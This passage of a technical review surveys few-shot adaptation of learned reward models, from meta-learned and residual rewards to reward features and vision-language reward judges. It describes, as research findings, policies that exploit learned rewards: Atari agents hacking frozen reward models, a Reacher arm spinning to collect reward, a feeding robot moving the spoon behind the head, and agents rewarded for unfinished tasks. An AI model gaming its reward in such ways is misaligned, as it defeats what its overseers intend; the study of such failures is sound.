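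Hejna and Sadigh compared their method with PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns the reward for a single task from scratch. On six tasks absent from the pre-training data, they gave both methods a twentieth of the comparisons PEBBLE had originally used. This came to 200 for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. PEBBLE learned no useful policy with so few. The pre-trained reward models gave success rates near 100% on almost all the tasks, and the final policy did as well as one trained on the simulator's true reward on every task except the button press. Halving the budgets made little difference on three of the tasks. However, the labels came from the simulator and contained no mistakes, and the two largest budgets are far more than one person could supply.

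The budgets were smaller when a person made the comparisons. One user, already familiar with this kind of training, gave 36 comparisons for guiding a moving point to a hidden goal, 48 for a simple jointed arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. Pre-training led to higher true reward than PEBBLE on the first two tasks, and PEBBLE failed completely on the window-closing task.

The results were different on the door-closing task, where PEBBLE made real progress. A robot can close the door by slamming its arm into it, but the pre-trained reward model gave higher reward to grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh describe this as over-regularisation, meaning that the prior kept the new reward too close to the old ones. They expect training a reward model from scratch to work better than adapting one when the new task is very unlike the earlier ones. Some owners might object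 to a robot slamming their door, but the simulator checks only that the door ends up shut.

Four users also gave 48 answers each for the jointed arm. The policies performed reasonably well when at least 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward, and worse below that. The 95% stopping rule may contribute to this drop. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, a reward model that agrees with 95 of the answers must reproduce at least 15 of the wrong ones.

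Finally, Hejna and Sadigh trained policies in simulation, again with simulated labels, and ran them on a real Franka Panda robot arm. For two unseen goals in a reaching task, the arm stopped on average 6.1 and 5.6 cm away, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm under PEBBLE. When the arm pushed a block, the block ended on average 18.8 and 5.6 cm from its two goals, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 cm under PEBBLE. These are clear improvements, but every average falls outside the researchers' success margins of 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

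Retraining every weight also risks catastrophic reward forgetting, in which training on a few new comparisons can erase what the reward model had learned about its original task. Low-rank adaptation, which Marta and colleagues tested on robots, reduces the number of adjustable weights by training only a small addition to each layer.

### Adding a bounded correction

A developer can also leave the earlier reward untouched and train a second network to correct it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write the result as

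r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

Here s is the robot's situation, a is its action, r₀ is the fixed prior reward, and r′ is the correction learned from the comparisons. The prior reward can be an engineer's formula, a program written by a language model, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. The last layer of the correction network keeps its output between −1 and 1, so the researchers rescale priors that are too large for it to correct.

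Because the correction is bounded, it can change the difference in reward between two steps by at most 2. If the prior scores a bad step more than 2 above a good one, no number of labels can reverse the order. The bound also prevents a single wrong label from creating an unlimited gap in reward, which an unconstrained fit allows.

Keeping the prior fixed also avoided a failure of ordinary fine-tuning. In a button-pressing task, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time with a reward learned from demonstrations and then fine-tuned on comparisons. It succeeded 100% of the time when the reward learned from demonstrations was kept fixed and a learned correction was added. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the abrupt change in training signal when a network moves from fitting demonstrations to fitting comparisons.

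A prior can introduce its own exploitable faults. For a simulated two-legged walker, GPT-5 wrote a reward that added up scores for speed, upright posture and height, so a walker that stood still could collect half of the maximum reward. The benchmark's true reward multiplies posture by a term for speed, so standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum. The GPT-5 reward also penalised walking faster than the target speed, even though the task allows it. If the comparisons never pair a stationary walker with a moving one, they provide little evidence for correcting the reward for standing still.

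Most of the experiments used more labels than a person would give, typically 5,000 simulated comparisons in a Meta-World run. Correcting a prior still worked better than PEBBLE when Cao and colleagues cut the total to 500 or 1,250. Under the tightest limits, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while corrected hand-written or GPT-5 priors had success rates of at least 85%. The correction also helped when added to another method that used only 100 comparisons for the button task.

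The priors also helped when some labels were wrong. With 10% of the labels wrong, success at pressing the button was 16% without a prior and 99% with a hand-written one. With 15% wrong, it was 2% without a prior and 46% with one. Policies trained on a prior alone never exceeded 60% success, so the labels still mattered. In one test, the researchers reversed the sign of a prior, and the policy still reached 100% success. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that low values are good, though learning this from a few dozen labels would probably be much harder.

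Five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the resulting policy succeeded more often than PEBBLE's. The interface displayed each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so these labels may have been cleaner than unaided judgements. Cao and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to a Franka arm. After 800,000 training steps, the arm picked up an object and moved it to a goal in 95% of attempts, while PEBBLE never succeeded. However, at the stated rate of 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, that much training requires about 8,000 simulated labels.

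### Choosing among known tasks

An even more limited use of new labels is to identify which of many familiar tasks the person has in mind. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called ANOLE, which trains one policy in advance for a family of tasks, such as running in different directions. The policy takes as input an embedding, a short list of numbers that identifies the task. A second network predicts, for any embedding, which of two trajectories someone with that task in mind would prefer. To adapt, ANOLE draws a pool of candidate embeddings, collects ten comparisons, and keeps the candidate whose predictions disagree with the fewest answers.

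Ordinary binary search would discard every candidate task that disagreed with an answer, so one mistaken answer could eliminate the right task. ANOLE instead allows a set number of mistakes and weights each candidate by how many patterns of future mistakes would keep it within that limit. With ten questions and up to two mistakes, a candidate starts with a weight of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, counting the ways to make zero, one or two mistakes. Its weight falls to 46 if the first answer matches its prediction and to 10 if it doesn't. A third mismatch reduces it to zero. For each question, ANOLE looks for a pair of trajectories for which either answer would remove as close to half the total remaining weight as possible.

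Ten two-way answers have 1,024 possible combinations. For a candidate task to be identifiable despite up to two mistakes, it needs 56 of those combinations to itself, so ten answers can reliably separate at most 18 tasks. This may be enough if neighbouring tasks call for similar behaviour, such as running in two directions a few degrees apart.

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six benchmarks with simulated robots, flipping each answer with 20% probability. At that rate, more than two of the ten answers are wrong 32% of the time, so there are often more mistakes than the two ANOLE allows for. ANOLE still achieved higher true reward than binary search or random questions. With error-free answers, binary search did just as well. In a small trial, a person gave wrong answers 6.2% of the time, but that person was judging by a goal the researchers had assigned, which is easier to do consistently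 than expressing one's own preference.

Over-optimisation is unlikely with ANOLE because the policy learned its behaviours earlier, from known rewards, and no further training pushes it towards trajectories that the preference predictor overrates. If the wrong embedding is chosen, the policy performs the wrong task competently. However, ANOLE can't learn a task outside the family. It also assumes that only the goal changes, while the robot and its surroundings behave as before.

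### Fitting a few mixing weights

For language models, the usual compromise is to describe each person by a few weights on shared features. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* fits the features and each rater's weights together, using comparisons from many raters and a record of who made each one. The reward is the weighted sum η · φ(x, y), where φ are the features and η are the person's weights. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights are fitted. This is logistic regression, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

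Suppose three features score a response for detail, warmth and use of examples. Features learned by a network rarely have such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same. The adaptation starts from the average user's weights of 1, 1 and 1. The new user's true weights are −1, 1 and 0.5, so this person dislikes detail. The user compares response A, which scores 2, 1 and 0 on the three features, with response B, which scores 0, 2 and 1. The starting weights give both responses a reward of 3, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice. The true rewards are −1 for A and 2.5 for B, and the user chooses B.

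One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

step size × (1 − predicted probability of the choice) × (features of chosen response − features of rejected response)

With a step size of 0.5, the update is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2, 1, 1), and the weights become 0.5, 1.25 and 1.25. The model now gives B an 82% chance. This prediction is much better, but the weight on detail is still positive when it should be negative. B was also warmer and had more examples, so the label alone is not enough to identify the user's dislike of detail. A policy optimised against these weights would gain 0.5 in learned reward and lose 1 in true reward for each unit of detail it added.

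More labels of the same kind correct the error slowly. With one step per label, the weight on detail is still 0.05 after five such labels and turns negative only with the sixth. If the second comparison instead pairs two responses that differ only in detail, by two units, and the user chooses the less detailed one, a single step moves the weight from 0.5 to −0.23. The model would still give warmth and examples equal weight, although the user values warmth twice as much, because neither comparison distinguished their effects.

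The reward-features study used simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible users. The reward models never saw these properties directly and had to learn their own features from about 61,000 examples. With ten labels from each of 500 new users, a model with 32 features predicted their choices correctly about 70% of the time. Ten labels are too few to determine 32 weights, so this accuracy depends heavily on the learned features. About 30 labels per user gave most of the benefit.

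The source of the features was critical. Refitting only the last layer to a new user did not improve an ordinary reward model, which had been trained without regard to who gave each label. Small neural networks with more adjustable weights also did poorly on ten labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both from 2024, performed no better than chance when given ten of a user's comparisons in the prompt.

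The study's theory also implies that, for a fixed total number of labels, the bound on the error is lowest when the earlier data comes from as many different people as possible. If the number of raters is fixed, some error remains however many labels each one gives, because the raters are only a sample of the population.

The researchers then optimised against the reward adapted with 30 labels per user, using best-of-n sampling with up to 40 responses per prompt. They used the simulated user's true score to compare each selected response with the one an unadapted reward model selected. The adapted model's selections won more often as n increased. Best-of-40 is fairly light optimisation, with a divergence of 2.7 nats. A win rate against another reward model at the same n also cannot show whether the selected responses got better or worse in absolute terms.

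*One Adapts to Any* combines mixing weights with MAML in a method called Meta Reward Modeling. Each user's reward is a mixture of two base rewards. The outer step adjusts the base rewards and the weights from which every user starts, with extra emphasis on users whom the model still predicts badly after adaptation. A new user's comparisons then change only the two mixing weights, in one or a few gradient steps. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged, so the labels need to determine little more than the weights' relative size.

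Meta Reward Modeling predicted new users' choices slightly better than one reward model shared by everyone. On PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people with differing views, each new user supplied about three dialogues, and the method predicted 65.2% of their choices, compared with 64.2% for the shared model. On Reddit summaries, with 50 comparisons per new user, the figures were 69.6% and 67.8%. For the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users, one version averaged 38%, which is worse than guessing. Some of that must be chance, since each person had only a few test dialogues and the calculation picks out the lowest scores.

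The study measured only prediction accuracy. It did not train a policy or have anyone judge generated text. It warns that personalisation can make reward hacking worse, because a reward function learned from narrow feedback is more likely to overfit and reward shortcuts that the user does not want. The three-weight example has this fault after its first label.

### Using the comparisons as input

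A reward model can also adapt without changing its weights. It takes the new user's comparisons as an additional input, which it has learned to use by training on many earlier users. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, built from neural processes, a type of network that makes predictions from a variable number of examples. One network converts each comparison into a list of numbers. The model averages these lists, and a second network converts the average into an embedding of the user. A third network uses that embedding to score any response. During training, the researchers repeatedly pick a user, give the model some of that user's comparisons, and adjust all three networks to predict the rest.

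In a simple test with two types of user, the model's accuracy was 75% with no comparisons, 88% with three and 97% with ten. Kobalczyk and colleagues then simulated users who judged real chatbot responses by either helpfulness or honesty, and kept only the pairs of responses on which the two types disagreed. With ten comparisons, the model was nearly as accurate as separate reward models trained for each type.

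That selection matters because a comparison carries no information about the user's type when both types would choose the same response. Suppose the two types would choose differently on a share c of pairs, and users make no mistakes. After n comparisons, the chance that none of the pairs separates the types is (1 − c)ⁿ, in which case a guess is wrong half the time. If the types differ on a quarter of pairs, the error rate is 37.5% after one comparison and 2.8% after ten. If they differ on only one pair in twenty, the error rate is still 30% after ten. Kobalczyk and colleagues derive the result for one comparison and confirm that accuracy drops as informative pairs become rarer.

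They also adapted a policy directly, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats a multiple of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) as the reward, so a response has a high reward if the policy makes it more likely than the reference policy does. In their version, the user's comparisons rescale parts of the language model, and one set of trained weights serves every user. They tested only whether the preferred response in held-out pairs had the higher implied reward, and did not evaluate any text the policy generated.

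Singh, Hsu and colleagues introduced a closely related method, few-shot preference optimisation, in 2025. *One Adapts to Any* describes it as a combination of meta-learning and DPO that personalises the language model's responses directly. Such methods leave no separate reward model to exploit, but a policy can still rank the labelled pairs correctly while writing responses the user dislikes.

Researchers dispute whether choices alone carry enough information for this approach. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that they do not when a new user differs from those in training. Their proof concerns a simplified, single-layer transformer, the kind of network used in language models. For each comparison, it subtracts the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. It then averages these differences and multiplies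 the average by a fixed matrix to estimate the user's weights.

The error arises because the average does not grow in proportion to the weights. Suppose each comparison varies one feature by one unit. For a user whose weight on that feature is θ, the average difference is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. A multiplier that turns 0.46 into 1 turns 0.96 into only 2.1, so a user with weights of 4 and 1 on two features looks like one with weights of 2.1 and 1. This user would usually prefer a response that is one unit better on the first feature and three units worse on the second, but the model predicts the opposite.

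People choose less consistently when the gap in reward is small, so logistic regression on enough of the same comparisons would recover both weights. The obstacle in the proof is therefore the fixed multiplication, not a lack of information in the choices. Sun and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy in GPT-2, a small but complete language model, which suggests but does not prove that the problem is wider.

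Their remedy is to record how long people take to answer. They use a standard model of decision-making in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, faster when the gap in reward is larger. If a choice counts as +1 for one response and −1 for the other, then

reward gap = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

In the model's units, a gap of 1 gives an average choice of 0.46 and an average response time of 0.23, while a gap of 4 gives 0.96 and 0.12. At a gap of 4, the average choice is close to its maximum, but the response time is still informative.

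On simulated data, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar types of user from 69.4% to 87.5%, while accuracy on familiar types fell from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. Response times raised accuracy on people held out of training from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 comparisons as input, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% with four. The theory relies on averages over many people who share the same reward function, although the method is meant to adapt to individuals. Response times can also be hard to collect reliably, and the study did not train a policy.

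### Which methods faced optimisation

Prediction accuracy cannot reveal reward misidentification, so in the most useful tests, researchers optimised behaviour against the adapted reward and then judged that behaviour by a different measure. The robot studies did this routinely, but most of the language-model studies only tested how well the adapted model predicted held-out choices.

| Method | What the new labels change | Labels per task or user | Policy trained? | Independent measure |
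|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML for rewards, Hejna and Sadigh | All reward-model weights | 200 to 2,500 simulated; 36 to 100 human | Yes | Task success, true reward or distance from goal |
| Residual reward, Cao and colleagues | A bounded correction | 100 to 5,000 simulated in the benchmarks; 400 human | Yes | Task success or true reward |
| ANOLE, Ren and colleagues | The choice of task embedding | 10 | Yes, before adaptation | True reward |
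| Reward features, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* | Mixing weights | 10 to 50 | No, but best-of-n with up to 40 responses | Simulated users' true scores |
| Meta Reward Modeling, *One Adapts to Any* | Two mixing weights | About 3 dialogues or 50 comparisons | No | None; prediction accuracy only |
| Neural-process reward model, Kobalczyk and colleagues | No weights | Up to 10 | No | None; prediction accuracy only |
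| Neural-process DPO, Kobalczyk and colleagues | No trained weights; comparisons rescale the policy | Up to 6 in training | Yes | None; accuracy of the implied reward only |
| In-context adaptation, Sun and colleagues | No weights | 4 to 16 in the human data | No | None; prediction accuracy only |

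## Evidence from robots and simulated control

It is easiest to see a policy exploit a learned reward in simulated tasks, because the simulator already has a true reward function. Researchers can hide this function from the agent, use it in place of a person to label preference comparisons, and then score the trained policy with it.

### Reward models frozen too early

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that collecting all their comparisons at the start of training produced reward models that captured only part of the true reward, because the labelled clips showed only the policy's early attempts. In the Atari game Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. When labellers kept comparing clips throughout training, they could mark such behaviour down as it appeared.

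Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found the same pattern with better reward models. Their agents learned nine Atari games by imitating human experts and then training on up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them answered by the simulator. The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents that had trained alongside the reward model. The new agents had found loopholes that raised the learned reward without raising the game score. The researchers saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

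These frozen reward models were trained on thousands of labels, but the labels covered the first agent's mistakes, and a new agent can make different ones. A small labelling budget creates a similar risk, since the reward model is frozen once the budget runs out.

### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) was the first systematic study of reward misidentification, and it used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to get attempts of varying quality.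 The simulator compared these attempts without error. The researchers fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons and trained a new policy against it.

In Reacher, the reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, which rules out a poor fit to the data. The policy trained against it still reached the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. Under the learned reward, the failing policy averaged a total of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so reinforcement learning had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly. The learned reward was also higher for the worse policy in Feeding (277 to 124) and Itch Scratching (16.6 to 10.3).

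The failing Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received each joint's speed as an input. In the labelled attempts, high speed was slightly more common when the reward was high, so the reward model learned to reward speed a little. Suppose it adds 0.01 per unit of speed, and speeds in the labelled attempts stay below 5. Speed then adds at most 0.05 to the reward for a step, too little to change the result of many comparisons. An arm spinning at a speed of 200 would gain 2 at every step, which could easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target.

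The reward model had correctly ranked an attempt with a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it had no labels for an arm that was both folded and spinning that fast. When the researchers removed irrelevant inputs, including joint angles and speeds, performance improved greatly.

The fault in Feeding involved a relevant input, the spoon's position, so removing irrelevant inputs did not help. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The true reward should fall as the distance |x| grows, so 0 is best. Most of the labelled attempts approached from the front, where x and |x| are the same, and the reward model learned to reward low values of x. In front of the mouth, −x correctly ranks a spoon at 0 above one at 5 or 10. But a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth scores 20, which is higher than the score of 0 for feeding the person.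 The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the head and even behind it.

Itch Scratching was harder still. A scratch requires contact near the right spot, movement since the last contact, and limited force. The reward model had all the inputs needed to identify a scratch, but it rewarded the motion of two joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. Adding labels, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that marked each successful scratch.

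### More labels of the same kind

Tien and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller sets of comparisons. The rows marked "true reward" show policies trained without a learned reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Held-out accuracy | Success | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | −13.3 |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5% | −11.9 |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | −42.7 |
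| Reacher | True reward | – | 83% | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | −153.0 |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 44% | −45.4 |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | −27.4 |
| Feeding | True reward | – | 99% | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | −56.6 |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | −68.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | −47.2 |
| Itch Scratching | True reward | – | 97% | 248.4 |

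More labels clearly helped in Feeding, though not enough. In Reacher, the largest set of labels gave the highest accuracy and the worst true return, and in Itch Scratching the number of labels made almost no difference to success. A shortage of labels is therefore not the only cause of reward misidentification.

The way the researchers built the sets helps explain this. The 52,326 comparisons are all the pairs of 324 attempts, and the 780 are all the pairs of 40. The larger set has 67 times as many comparisons but only eight times as many attempts, and every attempt comes from the same expert with some random actions mixed in. Extra pairs of this kind improve the reward model's ranking of familiar behaviour but can give it little information about fast spinning, which was absent from the labelled attempts.

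HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, was an exception. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward ranked a poor policy above the expert, but with 52,326 it ranked the expert far higher. The policy trained on this second reward still ran badly, which suggests that reinforcement learning failed. Tien and colleagues think the reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

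Labelling errors made misidentification worse. The researchers simulated a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model and so sometimes mislabels pairs with similar rewards. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, yet the policies were far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on fewer labels.

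Two attempted remedies also failed. In the first, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the labelled behaviour from the policy's, and used it to penalise the policy for moving away from the labelled behaviour. The results got worse, apparently because the policy could exploit the fixed classifier as well as the reward model. In the second, they collected new comparisons over 50 rounds, each with ten attempts by the latest policy. The policy still performed poorly, even though test error stayed low. This is hard to reconcile with the Atari results, where continued labelling prevented persistent hacking, but they describe this experiment as a preliminary exploration.

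The study shows that misidentification can happen even under favourable conditions, but not how often, because the researchers chose tasks that exhibited the problem. They also averaged over only three random seeds and used a reward network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The reward models had no earlier tasks to draw on. A large pretrained model might better represent what feeding a person involves, but the inputs and labels used here would be just as ambiguous for it.

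Chance can also decide whether a reward model picks up the right goal. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds in which a misleading cue accompanies success. In one, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. The labelled attempts usually end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success well, although the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. With standard reward learning, some of the five random seeds led to the right goal and others to the misleading one. The average return in the simplest world was 12.9, with a spread of 8.2.

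### When adaptation erases the original task

Tien and colleagues fitted reward models from scratch. The closest test of few-shot adaptation is *FLoRA*, in which Marta and colleagues adapted existing reward models so that a robot would do its original task in a new style.

In the main example, a simulated arm closes a drawer. The researchers first fitted a reward model to this task, then collected 200 simulated comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right. After plain fine-tuning, which updates every weight, the model gave high rewards in only a narrow region of the possible situations and actions. As a result of this catastrophic reward forgetting, the policy learned to avoid the left side but could fail to close the drawer and, for example, push the table from the right instead.

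Their remedy is low-rank adaptation, a method first developed for language models. Each layer of the network multiplies its input c by a matrix of weights, W. Low-rank adaptation freezes W and adds a second matrix, written as a product of two narrow ones:

output = W c + B A c

The hidden layers have 256 units, so W has 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights. With a rank of 16, B is 256 × 16 and A is 16 × 256, so each layer has 8,192 adjustable weights, an eighth of the number in W. B starts at zero, so the reward model initially gives exactly the original rewards. Whatever the labels, the added term can change a layer's output in at most 16 independent directions out of 256.

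The method limits the kinds of change that training can make, but even 8,192 weights per layer is far more than the number of labels, so the labels don't uniquely determine the new reward. Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that the old behaviour survives, because the added term can cancel part of the original output. But if the result is bad, the developer can delete the added term and recover the original reward model.

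Marta and colleagues tested the method on three Meta-World tasks and three simulated walking or running robots. A simulated labeller based its judgements on the sum of the original reward and a style reward, and made mistakes about 10% of the time. The table gives average returns over five seeds, where higher is better.

| Task | Labels | Original task: fine-tuning | Original task: low-rank | Style: fine-tuning | Style: low-rank |
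|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer-Close | 200 | 2,971 | 3,576 | −18 | −94 |
| Drawer-Close | 400 | 3,412 | 4,622 | −10.7 | −3.9 |
| Button-Press | 200 | 210 | 1,044 | −22 | −13 |
| Button-Press | 400 | 1,290 | 1,825 | −7.4 | −4.4 |
| Button-Press-Wall | 200 | 393 | 1,134 | −18 | −14 |
| Button-Press-Wall | 400 | 727 | 1,645 | −4.9 | −13.4 |
| Walker | 50 | 328 | 482 | 722 | 633 |
| Walker | 100 | 333 | 686 | 864 | 917 |
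| Cheetah | 20 | 210 | 429 | −56 | −92 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 319 | 450 | −45 | −41 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 99 | 166 | 806 | 861 |
| Quadruped | 100 | 118 | 191 | 844 | 870 |

Low-rank adaptation did better on the original task in all twelve cases, and better on style in eight. The largest relative gain was in Button-Press with 200 labels, where the return on the original task was five times as high. Some of the other gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds. In Drawer-Close with 200 labels, for instance, the return on the original task was 3,576 ± 927 for low-rank adaptation and 2,971 ± 854 for the comparison method.

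Fine-tuning had a much better style score in that last case, but the style reward only penalises the arm for being on the left, so an arm that stays on the right and never touches the drawer gets a perfect style score. The labels reflected the sum of the two rewards, and low-rank adaptation was still ahead on that sum, by 3,482 to 2,953.

A developer who still has the original comparisons can also mix them with the new ones. With 200 labels on Button-Press, this gave a return of 1,035 on the original task, almost as high as low-rank adaptation's, and a better style score of −4.9. But low-rank adaptation preserved the original task better in eleven of the twelve cases. Raising the weight on low-rank adaptation's added term improved the style but worsened performance on the original task, so a developer can adjust that weight to choose a compromise.

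### Adapted rewards on real robots

Marta and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on two real robots. The first, a four-legged robot called Spot, had to approach a person and stay on a particular side without colliding. The adaptation used 100 labels. The comparison included SURF, which extends a small set of labels by cropping the clips and adding the reward model's own confident predictions as labels.

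| Result on Spot, 20 attempts each | Fine-tuning | SURF | Low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 75% | 65% |
| Near-collisions | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Average final distance from goal | 0.61 m | 1.13 m | 0.59 m |

Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation had almost the same average distance from the goal, despite the large gap in their success rates. An attempt counted as a success if Spot came within 0.5 m of the goal, so many of the fine-tuned policy's failures may have been only slightly outside that limit. SURF succeeded in two more attempts than low-rank adaptation, a difference that could easily be chance, but it had eight near-collisions compared with two. A developer would choose SURF on success alone, but would probably choose low-rank adaptation if they cared about the person's safety.

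The second robot, a Franka arm, had to close a drawer slowly after adaptation with 200 labels. Over six attempts per method, it pushed the drawer in an average of 2.6 cm with low-rank adaptation, 1.4 cm with SURF and 0.05 cm with fine-tuning. No method closed the drawer completely, because the real drawer's spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

Simulated labellers answered the comparisons even for the real robots, although the researchers saw no difference when they answered them themselves. Each policy trained for a million steps, but the labels ran out after about 200,000, so the reward model stayed fixed for the last four-fifths of training, like those that Ibarz and colleagues froze.

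Forgetting, unlike over-optimisation, damages the reward model during fitting, so a developer can detect it before training any policy by testing the adapted model on comparisons from the original task. Marta and colleagues found such damage in the drawer reward. Fine-tuning moved it further from the original than low-rank adaptation did (0.327 against 0.216) on the EPIC distance, a measure of how much two reward functions differ. Over-optimisation appears only once the policy trains, and the study does not measure how much followed because it reports true returns without the matching learned rewards. Forgetting can still contribute to over-optimisation, because a reward model that no longer captures why an open drawer is bad leaves more bad behaviour for the policy to find.

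The study also does not show that Hejna and Sadigh's meta-learned reward models forget in this way. Marta and colleagues describe their fine-tuning baseline only as "akin to" that method, and plain fine-tuning lacks the method's specially trained starting weights. Hejna and Sadigh also wanted the robot to do a new task, so it did not matter whether the reward model still worked for the old ones.

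### Reward models that judge video

A newer approach starts from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a video of the robot and a description of the task, the model returns a score. It may need no comparisons for a new task, because it has already learned from internet-scale data what a closed drawer looks like. Its main weakness as a reward model is false positives, which are high scores for failed attempts.

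In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters on about 45,000 scored robot videos. The model scores each attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). On a benchmark of 2,831 videos with human-checked labels, its scores were off by 0.67 on average, the lowest error among the 22 models tested. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 Google model designed for robotics, was off by 0.91.

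The researchers then used both models to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in either model's training data. The arm started with a general policy and received a reward at the end of each attempt. For comparison, a person also rewarded successful attempts. Each figure below is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
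| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to an attempt in which the gripper collapsed beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When the researchers asked it to describe the video, it produced a description in which the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box. It also gave full marks for a monkey still hanging above the towel, and 2 out of 5 for a drawer the robot had opened. Because the scores were wrong in both directions, it is hard to say how much of the poor training came from false positives alone.

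Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) isolated their effect more clearly in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. At every step, they asked a general vision-language model whether a simulated robot had placed a nut on a peg, and used its yes-or-no answer as the reward. The agent collected more of this reward as training went on, but true success stayed at zero in all five seeds. On clips from successful demonstrations, the model's answer was yes for 5.3% of those showing the task unfinished and 0.6% of those showing it finished. An agent could therefore collect more reward by staying in an unfinished state than by completing the task.

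False positives do the most harm early in training, when real successes are rare. For a task in which a robot places a can in a container, the model accepted every finished clip and 26.1% of unfinished ones. Suppose the same rates apply to whole attempts and the policy succeeds once in 20. The 19 failures would earn about five rewards and the one success would earn one, so about 83% of the rewards would reinforce failed attempts. Missing some successes only slows learning, because the remaining rewards are correct.

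Gumbsch and colleagues reduce false positives with a method called Demo2Reward, which adapts the wording of the task description and leaves the model's weights alone. It uses 3 to 10 demonstrations, in which a person has marked when the task is complete. The method cuts each one off at every possible point to produce many clips of finished and unfinished attempts. A second vision-language model sees examples that the first one misjudged and writes a new description. The method keeps the new wording if it improves this score:

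share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority. A description that always produces "no" already scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers ran the search ten times, with 100 rewrites each time, and kept the best result.

For the can task, the new wording cut false positives on the demonstration clips from 26.1% to 0%, but also cut the share of finished clips accepted from 100% to 68.8%. Across four Meta-World tasks, with ten seeds each, Gumbsch and colleagues report gains in success of up to 40% for policies trained with the new wording rather than the original. On a real Franka arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts, averaged over three seeds, was 20% higher than with the original wording and matched that of a policy trained on a hand-written success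 test.

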